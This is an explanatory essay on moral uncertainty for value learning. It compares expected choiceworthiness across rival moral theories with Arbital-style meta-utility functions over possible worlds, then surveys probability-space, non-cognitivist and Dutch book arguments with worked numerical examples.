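# Moral uncertainty in value learning: credence in rival theories or beliefs about the world

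## Two ways to represent doubt about what is good

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what one morally ought to do that remains even when one knows all the relevant facts. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who has £20. She can spend it on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows what the money would do in either case, but she is unsure how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she does not know whether she is morally permitted to buy the meal.

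In writing on artificial intelligence, "moral uncertainty" also refers to an agent whose goals depend on a fact about the world that it has yet to find out. Unlike Alice, who divides her confidence among rival moral theories, this agent divides its confidence among ways the world might be and has a fixed rule for what to value in each. Both approaches use concepts from probability theory and the theory of rational choice, and only a few of these are needed to compare them.

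### Credence, events and expected utility

A credence is a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1. A case published by the philosopher Frank Jackson in 1991, and retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, shows how credences work. Jill, a physician, has three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. If we add to Jackson's case a laboratory test that indicates which drug is the cure and is right four times in five, Jill faces four possibilities.

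| Possibility | Credence before the test | Credence after the test names B |
|---|---|---|
| B cures, test names B | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| B cures, test names C | 0.1 | 0 |
| C cures, test names B | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| C cures, test names C | 0.4 | 0 |

The four rows are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, so they form a sample space. An event is a set of rows to which Jill can give a probability. "Drug B cures" is the event containing the first two rows, and its probability before the test is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Philosophers tend to speak of propositions instead of events, but the two are equivalent in this framework, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* identifies a proposition with the set of possibilities in which it is true. A proposition has probability 1 if it is true in every row and 0 if it is true in none.

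The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov gave the general definition in 1933, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* sets it out. A probability space has three parts, (Ω, F, P). Ω is the sample space. F is a collection of subsets of Ω, the events; it contains Ω itself, the complement of each of its members and the union of any two of them. P is a function that gives each member of F a number, under three conditions:

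- P(A) is never negative
- P(Ω) = 1
- P(A ∪ B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever A and B have no possibility in common.

F can contain all sixteen subsets of Jill's four rows. P assigns probabilities only to sets in F, so anyone assigning a probability to a claim must first show which set of possibilities the claim corresponds to.

Conditionalization is the rule for updating credences on new evidence. When the test result is B, Jill drops her credence in the second and fourth rows, which conflict with that result, to zero. The remaining credences, 0.4 and 0.1, add up to 0.5, so she divides each by 0.5 to make them sum to 1 again. The first row is still four times as probable as the third, and her credence that B cures has risen from 0.5 to 0.8.

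What Jill should do also depends on what is at stake. A utility measures how much reason there is to bring an outcome about, and an option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The encyclopedia's entry on moral decisions assigns +100 to a full cure, +90 to partial relief and −100 to the patient's death. Before the test, B and C each have an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, and A has 90. After the test, B rises to 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−100) = 60, still below A's 90. B would have the higher expected utility only if Jill's credence that it is the cure were above 0.95. So under expected utility theory, she should prescribe A, the one drug she knows is not the best of the three.

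### Credence spread over moral theories

The same arithmetic can apply to theories. MacAskill and his co-authors take a moral theory to score each option by its choiceworthiness, the strength of the reasons for choosing it. Not every theory yields numbers, but where theories do, and where the numbers are comparable, the expected choiceworthiness of an option is the average of its scores under the different theories, weighted by the agent's credence in each:

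EC(A) = cr(T₁) × CW₁(A) + cr(T₂) × CW₂(A) + …

Here cr(T₁) is the credence in the first theory and CW₁(A) is option A's score under that theory. MacAskill and colleagues defend the rule of choosing the option with the highest total.

Suppose that Alice has a credence of 0.25 in a theory on which a stranger's child counts for as much as she does, and 0.75 in a theory on which she owes strangers very little. Let the demanding theory score the nets at 40 and the meal at −60, and let the lenient theory score the nets at 8 and the meal at 12. (The scores are invented.) Then:

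- the nets have an expected choiceworthiness of 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 8 = 16
- the meal has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.25 × (−60) + 0.75 × 12 = −6.

Alice should buy the nets, even though she thinks there is a 75% chance that the meal is the better choice. The nets are better by 100 points if the demanding theory is true, while the meal is better by only 4 if the lenient theory is true. She should choose the meal only if her credence in the demanding theory falls below about 4%.

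Under a simpler rule, My Favorite Theory, Alice should follow whichever theory she finds most credible and go to dinner. MacAskill and colleagues object that the rule's verdicts depend on how one counts theories. In their example, Sophie must decide whether to kill one person to save ten. She has a credence of 0.6 in hedonistic utilitarianism, on which only total pleasure matters and which requires her to kill, and 0.4 in a theory that forbids it. She then notices that hedonistic utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions and gives each a credence of 0.3. Both versions still require her to kill, but the theory that forbids it is now her favorite, so the rule requires her to refrain. Averaging does not have this defect, since two versions that score the options alike together contribute exactly what the undivided theory did.

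Averaging has odd results of its own, as an example from the philosopher Luca Zanetti shows. An agent has a credence of 0.495 in each of two theories that give option C a score of 100 and option A a score of zero. The remaining 0.01 goes to a third theory, which gives A a score of 9,999. The expected choiceworthiness of C is 99 and that of A is 99.99, so under averaging the agent should choose A because of a theory it almost entirely disbelieves.

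The main argument for averaging is an analogy with cases like Jill's. *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (2025) reports the claim that, insofar as it is rational to maximize expected utility when in doubt about the facts, it is rational to maximize expected choiceworthiness when in doubt about morality. MacAskill and colleagues add that people apply expected utility to propositions of every kind, and that it would be arbitrary to make an exception for moral ones. Zanetti replies that risk analysts often treat different kinds of uncertainty differently, for example uncertainty due to chance and uncertainty due to ignorance. Others, including Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, reject the whole project. They hold that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles and on her beliefs about other matters, but not on how confident she is in any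 particular moral principle.

### Credence spread over possible worlds

The second representation comes from Arbital, a website of articles explaining mathematics and AI, to which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky contributed heavily. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, and an agent maximizes its expected value. In this representation, the correct utility function depends on which possible world is actual, where a possible world is a complete way things might be, specified as finely as the problem needs. Arbital's *Moral uncertainty* describes an agent that values cake at €8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and at €10 if he did not. The agent therefore has a motive to study political history, since history bears on which utility function is correct, though it will never be absolutely sure.

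For example, suppose the agent has a credence of 0.75 that Oswald was the killer. Cake is worth €8 to it if he was and €10 if he wasn't, so its expected value is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 10 = €8.50. If cake is the only thing on offer, and worth having at either value, evidence about the killer is worth nothing to the agent, because it will eat the cake either way. Now suppose it can choose between cake and a pie that is worth €9 in every world. Without further evidence, it takes the pie. If it could learn for certain who shot Kennedy, it would take the pie in the Oswald worlds and the cake in the others, for an expected value of 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 10 = €9.25. A conclusive answer is therefore worth up to 25 cents to this agent. Weaker evidence is worth something only if it could lower the agent's credence in Oswald's guilt below 0.5, the point at which cake becomes worth more than pie.

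The rule that covers both sets of worlds is a meta-utility function, a single utility function that behaves like different ordinary utility functions in different possible worlds. In *Meta-utility function*, Yudkowsky uses the term for any structure that combines several simple utility functions in this way, including one in which a switch's position determines which function the agent pursues. According to Arbital's *Preference framework*, moral uncertainty is the case in which the worlds are "potentially distinguishable by evidence". The switch differs from the Kennedy case in a way that matters for machines, because an agent may well be able to move a switch but can't change who shot Kennedy.

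### Where the two representations differ

Both representations lead to the same calculation, so we can't tell from the calculation alone which one an agent is using. If we replaced "the demanding theory is true" in Alice's case with "Oswald did not shoot Kennedy" and kept the weights and scores, the nets would still come out at 16 and the meal at −6.

The two approaches differ in what the uncertainty is about. Alice is unsure how much strangers matter, and she would remain unsure even if she had a complete description of the world in non-moral terms. The agent in the Kennedy example is unsure about an event in Dallas in 1963. It has no doubts about value, because its meta-utility function already states what cake is worth given each answer, and no evidence could persuade it that the value of cake doesn't depend on the assassination.

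The two kinds of doubt therefore differ in how evidence bears on them. Jill could strike out rows of her table because each row specified what the test would show. A moral theory alone does not predict what anyone will observe, and many philosophers would add that moral truths hold in every possible world or in none. Alice can read moral philosophy and test her theories against particular cases, but it is not obvious that this amounts to conditionalization. The agent with the meta-utility function, by contrast, can look for evidence in the archives. Arbital requires that some conceivable observation bear on the doubt, because an agent whose values depend on a coin toss that nobody can ever check will act on a fixed average.

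The two kinds of doubt are sometimes hard to tell apart. In another example from MacAskill and colleagues, Sophie is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is certain that she ought not to eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She has no idea whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what it takes to be a person. MacAskill and colleagues think it would be bizarre if she had to find out which before she could decide. Zanetti questions whether the case is possible, since someone who hesitates between moral theories must know what those theories prescribe, and should be able to tell how much of her doubt is moral. The distinction matters to the designer of a meta-utility function because research on chickens could settle a doubt about what they experience, while a doubt about what makes something a person can't be tested until the designer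 ties it to some fact.

Alice's calculation also assumed that one point on the demanding theory's scale equals one point on the lenient theory's, though neither theory has to include such an exchange rate. In the Kennedy example, whoever wrote the meta-utility function stipulated the rate by stating both values in euros.

These differences matter in practice for value learning, which means designing a machine to infer from evidence what it should pursue, instead of programming in a goal. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes one common account, on which such a machine should try to satisfy a person's preferences.

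A machine of this kind starts out uncertain about what is good, so its designers have to decide what its credences are about. They could assign credences to moral theories, which raises the question of whether a theory can be an event in a probability space, so that confidence in it obeys the same rules as Jill's confidence in a cure. They could instead model human preferences as facts about the world, which the machine can investigate as the Kennedy agent investigates history. A further question is what they could gain by leaving the facts open and restricting how the machine's distribution over values may change, which the machine's own actions may affect.

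## Can a moral theory be an event in a probability space?

Alice's credence of 0.25 in the demanding theory can obey the same rules as Jill's credence in a cure only if some set of possibilities corresponds to "the demanding theory is true", as two rows of Jill's table corresponded to "drug B cures". The obvious candidate is the set of possible worlds in which the theory is true. The main objection to giving moral theories probabilities is that, for any moral theory, this set contains either every world or none.

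### The necessity objection

The argument has two premises, and the rest follows from Kolmogorov's definition:

1. An event is a set of possible worlds, namely those in which some claim is true.
2. A basic moral truth holds in every possible world, and a basic moral falsehood holds in none.
3. So a moral theory corresponds either to the whole sample space Ω or to the empty set ∅.
4. P(Ω) = 1 and P(∅) = 0, so the probability of a moral theory is either 1 or 0.

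The argument applies only to basic claims. "Alice ought to buy the nets" is not basic, because it depends on whether the nets protect anyone from malaria, so the argument allows Alice to give it a probability of 0.6. We get a basic claim by moving all such facts into an if-clause, as in "If a gift would protect eight children at this cost to the giver, she ought to make it." A moral theory is in effect a very large collection of such conditionals.

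Vallinder (2018), in *Bayesian Variations*, gives two reasons for thinking that such claims are necessary. First, people use moral theories to judge situations that never arise, such as what Alice ought to have done had the nets cost £500, and a theory that held only in the actual world would not apply to them. The second reason is supervenience, the widely accepted principle that two cases can't differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral respect. If the gift is obligatory in one world, then by supervenience it is obligatory in any world with the same non-moral details. The conditional that links those details to the obligation is therefore true in every world.

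If the objection is sound, Alice's credences of 0.25 and 0.75 are incoherent, and no evidence could help her correct them. When she learns that an event E has occurred, conditionalization gives her a new credence in theory T:

P(T | E) = P(T ∩ E) / P(E)

If T is the whole space, T ∩ E is E and the result is 1. If T is the empty set, the result is 0. The objection also implies that clearly different theories can be the same event. Every false theory is the empty set, so if utilitarianism and Kant's ethics are both false, no one could find one more probable than the other.

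### Which kinds of probability allow a value in between

Whether a moral theory can be an event in a probability space depends largely on what a probability is supposed to measure. In *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, Sepielli considers whether each of the main interpretations of probability leaves room for a claim such as "utilitarianism has a 35% chance of being true".

| What the probability measures | Can a basic moral claim have a value between 0 and 1? |
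|---|---|
| Chance, as a feature of the world (an atom's chance of decaying within the hour) | No, if the claim is necessarily true or necessarily false |
| The confidence that a rational agent could have | Doubtful, since arguably only certainty about the correct theory is rational |
| The support that the evidence gives | Only if moral claims have evidence that comes in degrees, and not if evidence works by excluding metaphysically possible worlds |
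| How often something happens in a series of cases | No, because basic moral claims are timeless |
| A person's actual confidence | Yes |
| "Epistemic" probability, which expresses confidence without reporting it | Yes |

Someone can suspect that utilitarianism is true without being sure, so the easiest answer is to treat a moral theory's probability as a person's actual confidence in it. Sepielli finds this unsatisfactory. If the right decision depended only on a person's own confidence, a Nazi who was very sure of his moral views would have an excuse for what he did. People also don't normally guide their actions by looking inward. Someone who is certain the bridge is out follows the rule "if the bridge is out, turn back", not "if I believe the bridge is out, turn back".

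Sepielli therefore prefers epistemic probability. "The bridge is out" expresses a belief about the bridge, whereas "I believe that the bridge is out" reports a fact about the speaker. Similarly, "there is a 0.7 probability that the bridge is out" can express a credence of 0.7 without describing the speaker's mind. Sepielli sees no reason in principle why moral claims couldn't have intermediate probabilities of this sort, and he offers examples in which they seem to. One is the claim that you ought to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley. A common reason for denying it is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that intending a harm is worse than merely foreseeing it. If the doctrine turned out to be false, the claim would become more probable but not certain, since pushing the man might be wrong for some other reason.

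The difficulty Sepielli takes most seriously is that all basic moral truths seem equally accessible. A coin has a 50% probability of landing heads only relative to a set of facts that leaves out its exact spin and the air currents, which nobody can observe in time. If we included them, the probability would be close to 0 or 1. Ethics has nothing comparable to leave out, because there are "no moral features too small for the eye to see", and if people can discover moral truths by reflection alone, no moral truth seems further out of reach than any other. Sepielli suggests solving this with an account of how people acquire moral knowledge, which would show why some of it is harder to get, but he does not supply one.

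Even if this survey is right, it doesn't answer the necessity objection. If the demanding theory is the whole sample space or the empty set, Alice's 25% confidence in it breaks the rules of probability, even if she really has it, just as 25% confidence that 2 + 2 = 4 would. Answering the objection requires saying what the points of the sample space are.

### Worlds that could not have been actual

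The ancient Greeks called the evening star Hesperus and the morning star Phosphorus, but both are the planet Venus. A planet must be itself, so on the standard account there is no possible world in which Hesperus is not Phosphorus. As Vallinder points out, that makes "Hesperus is not Phosphorus" the same proposition as "2 + 2 = 5", although a Greek could have believed the first without believing the second. Limiting the sample space to what is metaphysically possible (ways things really could have been) therefore causes trouble for other claims as well as moral theories.

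One response is to treat the points as epistemic possibilities, ways things might be for all the agent knows. The logician Jaakko Hintikka proposed in 1975 that some of these could be impossible worlds, to represent people who have not worked out everything that follows from their beliefs. Alice's space would then contain points where the demanding theory is true and points where the lenient one is. At least one of these groups is impossible, but she doesn't know which, and she can divide her credence between them.

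The drawback is that someone has to decide which impossibilities to admit. If we admit too many, the probabilities of a claim and its negation can add up to more than 1. For example, a space could have three points with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2: one where only a claim A is true, one where only its negation is true, and one where both are true. A and its negation would then each have a probability of 0.6, for a total of 1.2. Kolmogorov's conditions still hold for the sets, but the set for "not A" is no longer the complement of the set for A. We can avoid this by admitting only points that are free of contradiction, however mistaken they are about ethics. This restriction is mild for moral theories, since nobody has shown that utilitarianism or any of its main rivals contradicts itself.

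A harder problem is that many philosophers think reflection alone can establish basic moral truths. If so, a perfect reasoner could rule out every point at which a false theory holds, and her credences would return to 1 and 0. The enlarged space therefore represents thinkers with limits, and whoever builds it needs to say what those limits are. This seems a reasonable requirement, since everyone who needs a theory of moral uncertainty has such limits.

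### Moral principles that could have been different

Other philosophers keep ordinary possible worlds but deny that basic moral truths hold in all of them. Kit Fine has argued that moral principles have their own kind of necessity, weaker than metaphysical necessity, and Gideon Rosen has developed the idea. Moral principles would then resemble laws of nature. Given the actual laws, nothing can travel faster than light, yet many philosophers think something does in some possible worlds with other laws. Similarly, given the actual moral principles, torturing someone for fun could never be right, but on this view there are metaphysically possible worlds with other principles.

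On this view, the formalism doesn't need to change. "Utilitarianism is true" corresponds to a set containing some but not all worlds, and it can have any probability. People can also still judge imaginary cases. We can keep the moral principles fixed when we ask what Alice ought to have done if the nets had cost £500, just as engineers keep the laws of nature fixed when they ask whether a bridge would have survived a stronger wind.

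This view gives up the strong form of supervenience. Two worlds could match atom for atom, with the same people suffering in the same ways, while torture is wrong in only one of them. Fine and Rosen accept this possibility and hold that moral facts depend on non-moral facts only by the weaker, moral kind of necessity. Many philosophers find the possibility too implausible to accept.

The view also fits only some morally uncertain people. Alice might be convinced that moral principles are necessary and still be unsure which ones are correct, as a mathematician can be sure that a conjecture is either necessarily true or necessarily false without knowing which. Her doubt is then not about which of several genuinely possible worlds she is in. If moral principles are in fact contingent, the formalism can represent her credences only by describing her uncertainty in a way she rejects, and if they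 are necessary, it can't represent her credences at all. It seems odd that the coherence of an ordinary doubt about charity should depend on a dispute in metaphysics.

### Sentences in place of worlds

Another approach, suggested by uncertainty in mathematics, is to assign probabilities to sentences, which requires no set of possible worlds. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, is unproved, and it is true either in all possible worlds or in none. Still, Bykvist, Björkholm and Olson (2020), in *Quasi-realism and normative certitude*, treat it as obvious that people can be more or less certain of the conjecture, just as they can of extraterrestrial life or of utilitarianism.

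A Boolean algebra gives the sentences the structure they need. It is a collection closed under "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬), with a top element ⊤, which is always true, and a bottom element ⊥, which is always false. The operations follow the usual laws of logic, such as A ∨ ¬A = ⊤ and A ∧ ¬A = ⊥. Kolmogorov's conditions carry over almost unchanged. ⊤ replaces Ω, and the probability of A ∨ B is the sum of the probabilities of A and B whenever A ∧ B = ⊥.

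Let U be the sentence "utilitarianism is the correct moral theory". If the algebra's laws don't reduce U to ⊤ or ⊥, P(U) can be 0.35, and P(¬U) is then 0.65.

Vallinder mentions that Ian Hacking (1967) and Haim Gaifman (2004) assigned probabilities to sentences to model people who don't know all the truths of logic. The approach has two drawbacks. The algebra has to use a weaker logic than the one we accept, because building in all of mathematics would reduce Goldbach's conjecture to ⊤ or ⊥, leaving no room for uncertainty about it. The algebra also treats sentences as unrelated unless we link them, so Alice could give "killing is wrong" a probability of 0.9 and "one ought not to kill" 0.2 without breaking any rule, until someone adds that the two mean the same.

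Starting with sentences still gives us a sample space. Marshall Stone proved in 1936 that every Boolean algebra has the same structure as some algebra of sets. Suppose our only basic sentences are U and M, "modesty is a virtue". We can treat the four ways to mark them true or false as four points, and U corresponds to the two points where it is marked true. Someone who starts with sentences and someone who starts with impossible worlds therefore do the same calculations. They disagree about whether a point is a complete description in some language or a way things could not have been.

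### Pairs of a world and a theory

Both approaches leave the contents of a point vague. Vallinder's own, more definite proposal represents a moral claim as the set of moral theories on which the claim is true. For example, "modesty is a virtue" is the set of all theories on which modesty is a virtue, and the claim that one particular form of utilitarianism is correct is the set containing only that theory. To combine moral and factual uncertainty, he pairs each theory with each possible world and uses the pairs as the points of the sample space.

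Here is a small case, based on a simplified version of Sophie's doubts about eating chicken. She considers two worlds: in w₁ chickens can suffer, and in w₂ they can't. She also considers two theories. On T₁ it is wrong to cause any suffering for the sake of a meal, and on T₂ only human suffering counts. This gives her four pairs:

Ω = {(w₁, T₁), (w₁, T₂), (w₂, T₁), (w₂, T₂)}

Suppose that her credences are as follows.

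| | T₁: all suffering counts | T₂: only human suffering counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁: chickens can suffer | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| w₂: chickens can't suffer | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The event "theory 1 is correct" is the T₁ column, {(w₁, T₁), (w₂, T₁)}, which is neither the whole space nor the empty set. Its probability is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. The event "chickens can suffer" is the top row, with a probability of 0.6. Vallinder calls a claim purely moral if its truth at a pair never depends on the world, and purely descriptive if it never depends on the theory. "Eating chicken is wrong" is neither. If we ignore other objections to eating chicken, it holds only at (w₁, T₁), where chickens suffer and their suffering counts, so its probability is 0.4.

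The table preserves what was right in the necessity objection, because T₁ is an entire column and so holds in both worlds or in neither. It also preserves supervenience, since the facts settle every moral question once we fix the theory. The only change is that each point now specifies a theory as well as a world.

Fact and theory are correlated in this example. If they were independent, each cell would be the product of its row and column totals, and (w₁, T₁) would have a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 instead of 0.4. Sophie might connect them because she thinks that drawing the line at our own species looks more arbitrary if even birds can suffer. If she learned that chickens do suffer, she would conditionalize by keeping the top row and dividing it by 0.6, and her credence in T₁ would rise from 0.5 to 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. If she learned that they don't, it would fall to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25.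 Observations can therefore bear on a moral theory even though the theory predicts none, but only because Sophie's credences already connected fact and theory. If she had treated them as independent, her credence in T₁ would have stayed at 0.5 whatever she learned about chickens, and nothing in the formalism rules that out.

MacAskill and his co-authors suppose that Sophie can't say how much of her doubt is moral. The pairs can represent her doubt too. The collection of events, F, could contain only four of the sixteen subsets of the four pairs: the empty set, {(w₁, T₁)}, the set of the other three pairs, and Ω. Sophie would then have a credence of 0.4 that eating chicken is wrong, but no defined credence in either theory.

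For his theories Vallinder borrows a definition from Franz Dietrich and Christian List. A theory has two parts. One part, N, picks out the properties that matter morally in each situation K, and the other, which we can write ≥, ranks sets of such properties by weight. N(x, K) stands for the morally relevant properties that option x has in K, and [K] for the options available. The permissible options are those that no alternative outweighs:

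D(K) = {x ∈ [K] : N(x, K) ≥ N(y, K) for all y ∈ [K]}

In the dinner example, T₁ counts "causes suffering" as relevant and T₂ counts "causes human suffering". Two theories might permit exactly the same acts for different reasons. A list of verdicts could not distinguish them, but here they are separate points in the probability space, so a person can be sure what to do and still divide her credence between the theories.

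For someone who believes in moral truths, the pairs are a version of the impossible-worlds approach. Only one theory is correct, so the pairs that contain any other theory describe something impossible. This version has the same drawbacks, but it makes clear which impossibilities are in the space. The philosopher Allan Gibbard, however, introduced pairs of this kind in 1990 for a view on which there are no moral truths to be uncertain about. In his version, a pair joins a possible world to a complete system of norms that someone might accept, and a moral statement rules out the pairs that conflict with it. Anyone who asserts that eating chicken is wrong rules out three of the four pairs in the table. Logic works as before, because "and", "or" and "not" still correspond to operations on sets.

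If no system of norms is correct, however, the 0.4 in the table can't be Sophie's confidence that T₁ is correct and that chickens suffer. It has to measure something else about her, and a suitable candidate has been hard to find.

### Confidence without moral facts

Non-cognitivism is the view that moral judgments are desires, or states much like desires, and not beliefs. To judge that stealing is wrong is, roughly, to disapprove of stealing. Michael Smith set out the difficulty in 2002 in *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation*. As Lenman (2003), in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, explains in reply, Smith distinguishes three ways in which a moral judgment can vary:

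- certitude, how confident a person is in the judgment
- importance, how much value or weight the judgment gives to something
- robustness, how stable the person's confidence is as new information comes in.

Certitude and importance vary independently. A person may be fairly unsure that an autonomous life has great value and very sure that bodily pleasure has moderate value. Robustness differs from both. MacAskill and colleagues describe someone who holds strong moral opinions but changes them with each newspaper she reads, and who therefore has high certitude and little robustness. Desires, however, seem to vary less. *Attitudinal Ambivalence* summarizes Smith's argument as the claim that they vary only in strength and in stability over time. Stability can represent robustness, but strength can't represent both certitude and importance.

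The formula for expected choiceworthiness multiplies a credence by a score, so it needs both numbers, but the strength of a desire gives only their product. A desire of strength 10 might reflect a credence of 0.1 in a claim that gives an act a score of 100, or a credence of 0.5 in one that gives it a score of 20.

Non-cognitivists could try to measure moral certitude by the strength of a desire about a desire. The strength of Mary's desire to keep her promises would be the importance she attaches to keeping them, and the strength of her desire to have that desire would be her certitude. Smith replied that this assignment is arbitrary and that the two strengths could equally well swap roles. MacAskill and colleagues add a case in which a demon threatens to harm Mary's family unless she desires to keep all her promises. The threat gives her a strong reason to want that desire, but it doesn't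 make her more certain that keeping promises is right.

Lenman's own answer is that a person who wonders whether something is wrong is wondering what an improved version of herself, perhaps better informed and cleverer, would want her to do. Her certitude is her confidence that the improved self would want it, and importance is how strongly that self would want it. How much she cares about following the advice is a separate quantity, which allows for people who fail to do what they judge best. In effect, this turns moral doubt into doubt about a fact, much like the Kennedy agent's. MacAskill and colleagues object that it therefore leaves out the doubt that needed explaining. Mary can be sure what her improved self would approve of, however we describe that self, and still ask whether it is right. Lenman allows that she might doubt whether her improved self would still endorse the standard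 by which it counts as improved, but that is also doubt about what an imagined person would think.

Michael Ridge tried to repair this by making certitude depend on both Mary's confidence about what an ideal adviser would approve of and the strength of her desire to do what the adviser approves of, relative to her other desires. MacAskill and colleagues object that falling in love would then make Mary less sure of all her moral judgments. If her desire to follow the adviser has a strength of 10 and her other desires average 5, its relative strength is 2. If love raises that average to 10, the relative strength drops to 1. If Ridge used absolute strength instead, a bout of depression would also make her less sure of all her moral judgments.

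Sepielli made a different proposal, using an attitude that the philosopher Mark Schroeder calls "being for". On this view, to think that murder is wrong is to be for blaming people for murder. The strength of the attitude represents how certain someone is, and the severity of the blame represents how wrong she thinks the act is. Someone who is strongly for blaming people mildly for tax evasion is sure that it is a minor wrong. Someone who is weakly for blaming people severely for eating factory-farmed chicken suspects that it is a major one. Bykvist and Olson (2012), in *Against the Being For Account of Normative Certitude*, reply that the strength of this attitude doesn't always match a person's certainty. A listless person may be less for praising charity work than she used to be without becoming less certain that it is right. A utilitarian can be certain that murder is wrong and yet not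 be for blaming murderers, because he thinks blame does more harm than good.

Confidence also needs an upper limit. A credence can't exceed 1, but we can always imagine a person wanting something more than she does. Sepielli sets the limit by analogy with P(Ω) = 1, so that everyone is for "blaming or not blaming" to degree 1. Bykvist and Olson find this absurd, because anyone slightly less than fully for blaming would have to prefer the empty alternative "blaming or not blaming" to blaming. They also consider a simpler rule, on which a person is for something to degree 1 when there is nothing she is more for. Under that rule, nobody could find utilitarianism more probable than any other theory without being fully certain of it. It is also unclear how to compare the strength of such an attitude with the strength of a belief, although people readily say they are more certain that 2 + 2 = 4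 than that utilitarianism is true.

More recent proposals take a different approach. John Eriksson and Ragnar Francén Olinder suggested in 2016 that moral uncertainty may resemble hesitation over a vague word, as when we hesitate to call a man with thinning hair bald. The comparison seems weak, since we don't think there is anything more to find out about the man's hair, whereas people do agonize over whether they owe their savings to charity. Bykvist and Olson (2017), in *Non-Cognitivism and Fundamental Moral Certitude*, argue that this account has the same problem as its predecessors. *Attitudinal Ambivalence* suggests that Smith may have overlooked that a person's desires can draw them towards a thing and away from it at the same time. MacAskill and colleagues conclude from the earlier proposals that non-cognitivist accounts face considerable obstacles, but they don't claim to have shown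 that none could succeed.

Perhaps it is a mistake to look for certitude inside the moral attitude. On a common view of credence, how confident a person is in a claim depends on what she would stake on it. Suppose a woman believes that God will punish her for lying if and only if lying is wrong. For her, telling a lie is a bet that lying is not wrong. If the punishment would take away 100 units of whatever she cares about, and she would lie for a gain of 10 but for nothing less, her credence that lying is wrong is 0.1, since 0.1 × 100 = 10. Non-cognitivists can use this measure too. It has an upper limit of 1, because someone certain that lying is wrong would not lie for any gain below 100, and it applies to claims about rain and arithmetic in the same way as to claims about lying. If depression dulled all the woman's desires equally, the ratio of gain to punishment would stay the same, and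 so would her credence.

Non-cognitivists still have to explain what the woman believes when she thinks "if lying is wrong, God will punish me", since she isn't disapproving of lying in that sentence. This is the Frege–Geach problem, which non-cognitivism faces whether or not it has an account of credence. Another problem is that most people don't believe in a God who punishes liars, and giving them that belief might change how wrong they think lying is. Believers in moral truth also face this second problem if they measure credences by bets. Finally, the numbers from such bets are probabilities only if a person's bets on different moral claims are coherent, and showing that they should be takes a further argument.

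## Must credences in moral theories obey the probability axioms?

A sample space of moral theories specifies what credences can be about, but it doesn't show that a rational person's credences must obey the probability axioms. Suppose Alice is certain that either the demanding theory or the lenient theory is correct, but has a credence of 0.25 in the first and 0.55 in the second. Her credences sum to 0.8, while Kolmogorov's axioms require them to sum to 1. Probabilism is the view that such credences are irrational. Vallinder asks whether three standard arguments for probabilism about ordinary facts also work for moral claims. He assumes that moral judgments are beliefs, which non-cognitivists deny, and sets aside objections that apply equally to assigning probabilities to tomorrow's weather.

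### Bets that lose whatever the truth is

If bets measure credences, someone with a credence of 0.3 in a claim should think £30 a fair price for buying or selling a bet that pays £100 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. A bookmaker can offer her a Dutch book, a set of bets on which she loses money whatever happens, if and only if her prices break the probability axioms. The conclusion of the Dutch book argument is that credences are irrational if they break the axioms.

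For example, suppose Alice thinks that some form of utilitarianism is probably correct but isn't convinced by either version she knows. Her credence is 0.3 in the version on which pleasure matters, 0.2 in the version on which satisfied preferences matter, and 0.6 in the claim that one of these two is correct. The two versions can't both be correct, so her credence in that claim should be 0.5. The bookmaker sells her a £100 bet on "one of the two" for £60. He also buys two £100 bets from her, one on the pleasure version for £30 and one on the preference version for £20. Alice has paid £60 and received £50.

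| Correct theory | Bet she bought | Bets she sold | Prices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure version | +£100 | −£100 | −£10 | −£10 |
| Preference version | +£100 | −£100 | −£10 | −£10 |
| Neither | £0 | £0 | −£10 | −£10 |

Together, the two bets she sold pay exactly what the bet she bought pays, but she valued the pair at £50 and the single bet at £60.

One objection is that nobody can settle a bet on a moral theory. Vallinder replies that people have credences about how fast the universe will expand after all intelligent life has died out, even though nobody could settle a bet on that either. We need only imagine someone who believes that God will tell her which theory is correct. Alice's payouts cancel, so she loses her £10 even if nobody settles the bets, but she would have had no reason to set those prices unless she expected the bets to pay.

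A more serious problem is that the value of money may depend on which moral theory is correct. Suppose Alice has a credence of 0.25 in the demanding theory and thinks that money is worth three times as much if that theory is correct, because she would then spend it on bed nets. She would pay £50 for a £100 bet on the theory, since a 25% chance of gaining £50 at triple value balances a 75% chance of losing £50. She would also pay £50 for the opposite bet. The bookmaker can't exploit her, because her prices add up to £100, but those prices don't match her credences.

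David Christensen answered in 2004 by considering a "simple agent" who values only money, and values every pound equally. If her credences make a set of bets look fair, and the set loses money whatever happens, her credences are defective, and they would be just as defective in someone with wider interests. Vallinder thinks this argument works as well for moral claims as for others, but it requires a person to price bets about morality while ignoring morality. Some philosophers think it irrational to act against one's own moral convictions in this way. Vallinder replies that a person can have moral doubts and still believe that prudence always comes before morality, and he accepts that anyone who rejects this reply will find the argument less compelling.

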